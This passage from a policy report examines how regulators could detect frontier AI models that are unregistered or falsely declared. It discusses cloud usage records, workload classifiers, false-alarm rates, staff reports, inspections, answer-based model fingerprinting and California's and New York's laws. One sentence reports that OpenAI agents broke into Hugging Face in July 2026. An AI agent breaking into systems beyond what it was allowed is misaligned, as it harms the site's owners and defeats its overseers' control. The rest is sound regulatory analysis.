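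Training compute is just as hard for a customer to see. Suppose developers offer 200 general-purpose models, of which 15 are above the threshold and one of those 15 is unregistered. A buyer would find 186 models without a registration number, 185 of which would be legal because they are below the threshold. If cautious buyers refused all 186, the law would hurt the developers of 185 legal models in order to catch one unregistered model. Something similar happens with E-Verify, where, Hahn complains, some employers dismiss workers over a mismatch before the workers have had a chance to correct it.

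The written declaration described earlier would spare buyers from guessing and give an inspector a document to examine. But a developer could falsely declare that its model was below the threshold, and the buyer would accept the statement in good faith. The developer would run little risk unless a regulator could establish how much compute the model took to train.

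## How an unregistered model would be detected

A regulator can act on a missing or false registration only if it discovers the problem. A well-known company may fail to file. A company unknown to the regulator, perhaps abroad, may train a large model without filing. A developer may file but give false information, such as understating its training compute. A product may run on a different model from the one its seller declared. No government has yet enforced a registry of frontier models, so the ratings in the table are inferences from research on each kind of evidence.

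| Case | How hard to detect | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A known developer does not file | Easy | Announcements, compared with the list of filings |
| An unknown or foreign developer does not file | Hard, unless it sells openly or rents from a domestic cloud provider | Usage records, chip sales, power use |
| A developer files false information | Easy for names and addresses, hard for training compute | Usage records, staff reports, inspections |
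| A product runs on a different model | Fairly easy if the regulator can question the declared model too, hard otherwise | Tests of the product's answers, invoices |

### Announcements and benchmark results

Developers usually announce their models to attract customers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) also requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a report before it deploys a new or substantially modified model, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). Even New York's small staff could compare those reports with the state's list of filings in an afternoon. The staff could also use the reports to identify developers that may soon pass New York's $500 million revenue threshold.

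Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, can help the regulator find models from unfamiliar companies. If such a model appears near the top of a public ranking, the regulator has a reason to ask how much compute the developer used to train it. The regulator can't work this out from the score alone, but it can estimate the training compute if the developer has published the number of parameters and the amount of training data, as in the earlier calculation for Llama 3.1.

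There is little public evidence about models that a developer keeps to itself. Narayan (2026) writes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that frontier developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in July 2026 were copies of an unreleased research model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, lists five obstacles to such a scheme, the first of which is unsanctioned use of a model, for instance inside the company that developed it.

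A registry that required developers to register each internal model would need evidence from somewhere other than the developer's website. Neither New York nor McKernon and colleagues would require such registration.

### What cloud usage records can show

Heim and colleagues explain how a cloud provider can tell how much compute a customer used, and for what type of work, without reading the customer's code or data.

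A cloud provider can measure a customer's compute most simply from the bill, using the same multiplication it would use for a new order. For a closer estimate, it can read counters inside the chips that record how many instructions they have run, or measure the data moving between machines. All these methods give only an upper limit on the compute used for any one model.

To identify the type of work, which Heim and colleagues call workload classification, the provider looks at how the machines behave. In 2024 they expected a frontier training run to have several recognisable features:

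- tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network;
- a fairly constant level of activity over the whole run;
- regular patterns of communication between the chips;
- little traffic to or from the internet.

A cluster that answers users' questions exchanges data with the outside world all day, and its load rises and falls with demand. Cloud providers keep billing records, which a customer can hardly alter. They also commonly record power use and network traffic, and some record how busy each chip is.

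Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that used such data to distinguish ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy, based on more than 3,000 jobs from a cluster at MIT. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 97% accuracy in separating training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work from the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip. The tests used 930 five-second recordings and included models absent from the classifier's training data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a similar classifier that relies on readings the chips already provide, so it doesn't slow the customer's work.

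Power use also differs between training and inference at the scale of a data centre. During training, thousands of chips reach peak power together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that in one study of cloud data centres, this left about 3% of power capacity to spare, compared with about 21% during inference.

These results don't show that a provider could reliably identify frontier training in practice. Heim and colleagues warn that researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, and that real customers' work varies more. Recognising training doesn't establish whether the model is a frontier model or whether it is registered, so the provider also needs the compute estimate and a search of the registry. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that current chips offer few readings that an outsider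 can rely on, which makes detection harder for a regulator that doesn't trust the owner of the machines.

#### Checking a filing against the records

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, but its cloud provider's records show that it used 1.5 × 10^26 in total. The developer says it used the rest for experiments. That is plausible, because the total is two and a half times the declared figure, and Egan and Heim thought a developer's total could be two to four times what the final run needs. The provider's records alone therefore can't prove that the declaration is false.

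If the provider's records also show that one continuous job used 90% of the compute, the declaration looks much less credible, because that job alone would have used 1.35 × 10^26. The regulator would then have good grounds to ask for the training logs. If the total were only 8 × 10^25, the records would support the developer's declaration, at least for training done with that provider.

### An illustration of false alarms

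Unregistered frontier training runs would be rare, so even an accurate test would be hard to use. Suppose cloud providers handle 20,000 large jobs in a year, 20 of which are unregistered frontier runs. A test that catches 95% of those runs and wrongly flags 1% of the other jobs would flag 19 unregistered runs and about 200 other jobs.

**True alarms: 20 × 0.95 = 19**

**False alarms: 19,980 × 0.01 ≈ 200**

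The test misses only one run, but only 19 of its 219 alarms, or about 9%, are real. If it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary jobs, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Concerned about this problem, Heim and colleagues say that even a 5% error rate may be too high, given what can follow when a provider reports a customer to a regulator.

Improving the test's detection rate would barely help, because catching all 20 runs would add one true alarm and leave the 200 false ones. Ruling out jobs that are too small would help far more. Suppose billing records show that only 400 of the 20,000 jobs used enough compute to approach the threshold, and all 20 unregistered runs are among them. The same test would then give 19 true alarms and about four false ones.

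The provider's response to an alarm matters even more. If it cut off every flagged customer at once, 200 innocent customers in the first version of the example would lose their computing power, some of them in the middle of valuable work. If it first asked them for a registration number or an explanation, most would lose only the time it takes to answer an email. Heim and colleagues recommend a similar process, in which customers would declare their intended use, software would compare the declaration with their pattern of use, and staff would look into the doubtful cases.

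Inquiring into 219 alarms at two working days each would take 438 working days, or about a year's work for two full-time staff. A large cloud company could afford that, but it would be a serious burden for a small state office, so it makes sense for providers to make the first inquiries and pass only the unexplained cases to the regulator.

### Chip sales and electricity

When a developer trains on its own machines and doesn't share its usage records, the regulator can still look for the machines. The 29,000 H100 chips in the earlier example would draw about 41 megawatts, including servers and cooling. A site that size needs a large grid connection and usually building permits, and the chip maker or its distributor will have a record of the sale.

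This evidence shows only what a company could do with its chips. A company could use the same data centre to train one frontier model, train fifty small ones or answer customers' questions. Power measurements might help distinguish these uses, but the 97% result came from a probe on a single chip, while a meter at the edge of a data centre records the combined power use of everything inside. Sales and power data are most useful for deciding which companies to question. They are less useful abroad, where the regulator may have no right to see the records or visit the site.

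### Reports from staff

Employees can report what outside records don't show. Those who run a training cluster know roughly how much compute a model took, and others may know that the company uses an undeclared model internally. Suppose 50 people know that a filing is false and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one does is

**1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%**

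With only five such people it falls to about 10%. These figures are only a rough guide because colleagues influence one another. Even 64% is below the roughly 80% at which filing became worthwhile in the earlier calculation for New York.

The law can raise those odds by protecting people who report. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report violations of the Act or serious dangers to the public. But late amendments narrowed that group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The Act covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only keeps the training cluster running may not qualify, even though they could know the compute figure better than anyone on the safety team.

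California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a breach of the law, but failing to register isn't a breach there because SB 53 doesn't require registration. It will be a breach in New York, where Section 740 of the Labor Law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal. That should cover an engineer who reports an employer for not filing. A registration law could remove any doubt by protecting everyone who works on a model, including contractors.

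An employee's report may also be mistaken, or come from someone with a grudge, so it is best treated as a reason to check the records, like an alarm from a classifier. It will usually be a better lead than an alarm, because the employee can name the model and say where the evidence is.

### Inspections

The most conclusive evidence of training compute is in the developer's own files. A model's configuration file gives the number of parameters, and the training logs record how much data the model processed. If an inspector finds 10^12 active parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens, the rule of thumb from the Llama example gives

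**6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP**

A developer that had declared 6 × 10^25 would have to explain the difference. The inspector could compare the logs with another company's invoices for computing power.

Inspections are expensive and intrusive, and an inspector has to know where to go. They are therefore much better for catching false filings by known developers than for finding unknown developers. A regulator could inspect a few registered developers at random each year, which would give all of them a reason to file accurately. It could reserve other inspections for cases where usage records or an employee's report had raised doubts.

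### Identifying a model from its answers

When a regulator suspects that a product runs on a different model from the one declared, it can question the product as any customer would. The answers can reveal the model because models differ in how they respond to the same question. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) repeatedly asked models to name a random number between 1 and 100. One of Alibaba's Qwen models answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 answered 47 most often and Meta's Llama 3.3 answered 53 most often.

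Bruckner put ten such questions to 165 models in four languages and compared how often each answer came up. To check a product, a tester would compare its answers with those from a trusted copy of the declared model. The method rejects 7.3% of genuine models and accepts 7.3% of impostors when the cut-off is set to make the two error rates equal. Collecting the answers cost about $0.21 per model.

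An older method, LLMmap, uses eight specially written questions. It distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026). *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used it to test 24 services from three unofficial resellers that claim to offer well-known models, and 11 failed. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5, for example, answered more like a small open-weight model from China. The researchers also checked the method on six services they set up themselves, and it was right 96% of the time.

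#### Models inside other products

The hospital's letter-writing program is harder to test than a plain chatbot, because the software company's instructions shape every answer and the program may refuse questions on other subjects. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) therefore ask such products about their own subject and check which known model would be most likely to give those replies. They tested 12 models under 18 sets of instructions, and the method identified the right model from 27 candidates 80.6% of the time.

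A seller might also use the declared model for most requests and a cheaper one for the rest. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test in which the tester runs the declared model on its own computer and measures how unlikely that model would be to give each of the product's answers. The tester then adjusts for harmless differences in settings, which shift all the scores together, and counts the answers that still look out of place. When a different model produced 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases, using 200 requests that cost less than $0.16 in fees. But in one case, where the substitute was the previous version of the declared model, it detected nothing.

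For a fine-tuned model, the regulator needs to know which registered model it came from. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to which the original model consistently gives wrong answers that unrelated models seldom give. A model derived from it tends to repeat these mistakes, which could help a regulator confirm that a modified model belongs under the registration number its seller has given.

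| Test | What it tries to establish | Result | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap, as tested by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues | Whether a service runs the model it claims | Missed 5% of substitutes, wrongly flagged 3% of honest services | Past answers from each known model |
| Bruckner | The same | 7.3% error in each direction | Answers from a trusted copy |
| Li and colleagues | Which of 27 models a product uses | Right 80.6% of the time | Access to all 27 |
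| *API-TAIL* | Whether a different model gives some of the answers | At least 69% detection in 13 of 16 settings, with at most 6.9% of honest services flagged | The declared model's parameters |
| Zhang, Safronov and Martin | Whether one model derives from another | Found 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate | Detailed outputs from the original model |

#### What a mismatch means

Honest companies can fail these tests. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* stresses that providers keep changing the software and settings with which they run a model, so its answers may drift even though nobody has replaced it. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers offering the same model, and in ten pairs the answers differed about as much as those of two different models. A drop in quality doesn't prove that a model has been replaced either. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found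 that resellers' versions of one Gemini model scored about 37% on medical questions, against 84% for Google's own service, yet LLMmap still identified the model correctly.

A match between models also needs careful interpretation. Bruckner found that a model the software company Writer sells as its own was statistically indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen model, but presents this as a measurement, not an accusation of fraud. A regulator with that result could reasonably ask the seller who trained the model and whose registration covers it. The seller's contracts and files should contain the answer.

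The tests are weakest when a product contains a model the regulator has never seen. Li and colleagues' method can return "none of these" if the best match barely beats the second best. A stricter cut-off makes it better at recognising unfamiliar models but worse at naming familiar ones. Even a correct "none of these" wouldn't show that anyone had broken the law, since no test of a model's answers measures training compute.

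The published accuracy figures may also be too high for frontier models, because most of the experiments used smaller or older models. Bruckner had to leave out models that always reason at length before they answer, including some flagship models.

A registry could make these tests more useful by collecting a model's answers to a standard set of questions when the developer registers it and after each major update. At Bruckner's prices, this would cost almost nothing. It would be better for the developer to run any test that requires the model's parameters, since it would rather not hand them over and has its own reasons to find resellers that misuse its name.

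### What state agencies can verify

California has gone further than most governments in asking its agencies to check developers' claims. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published on 10 November 2026, describes SB 53 as a bargain. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and it empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims about risks and how well those practices work.

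California officials can check whether a known developer has published its safety framework and a report on each new model, and compare these with the incident reports and risk summaries it sends the state in confidence. An incident involving a model that appears in none of the public reports would be an obvious reason to investigate. But California has no registry to check a model against, and its agencies start from what developers disclose, so they have little to verify when a developer discloses nothing.

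The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is more critical. It argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Both accounts can be true, because an agency may have the authority to check a claim but no routine way to find out which claims are false. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that it gets enough information about serious incidents.

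Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing expertise. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but legislators are still learning about the pitfalls. A safety audit wouldn't necessarily reveal how much compute went into a model, so auditors serving a registry would have to be told to check the training logs and compute bills.

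States could also share information. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Narayan suggests that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. If a developer reported an incident in California but had not filed in New York, New York officials would then learn of the incident.

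None of this gives a state agency regular access to cloud usage records, which would be the best way to find an unknown developer. Neither SB 53 nor New York's law puts any duty on cloud providers. An unannounced model trained on a company's own machines or in another country could stay hidden for a long time unless an employee reports it. Nobody can say how common such models are, because regulators can count only the ones they find.
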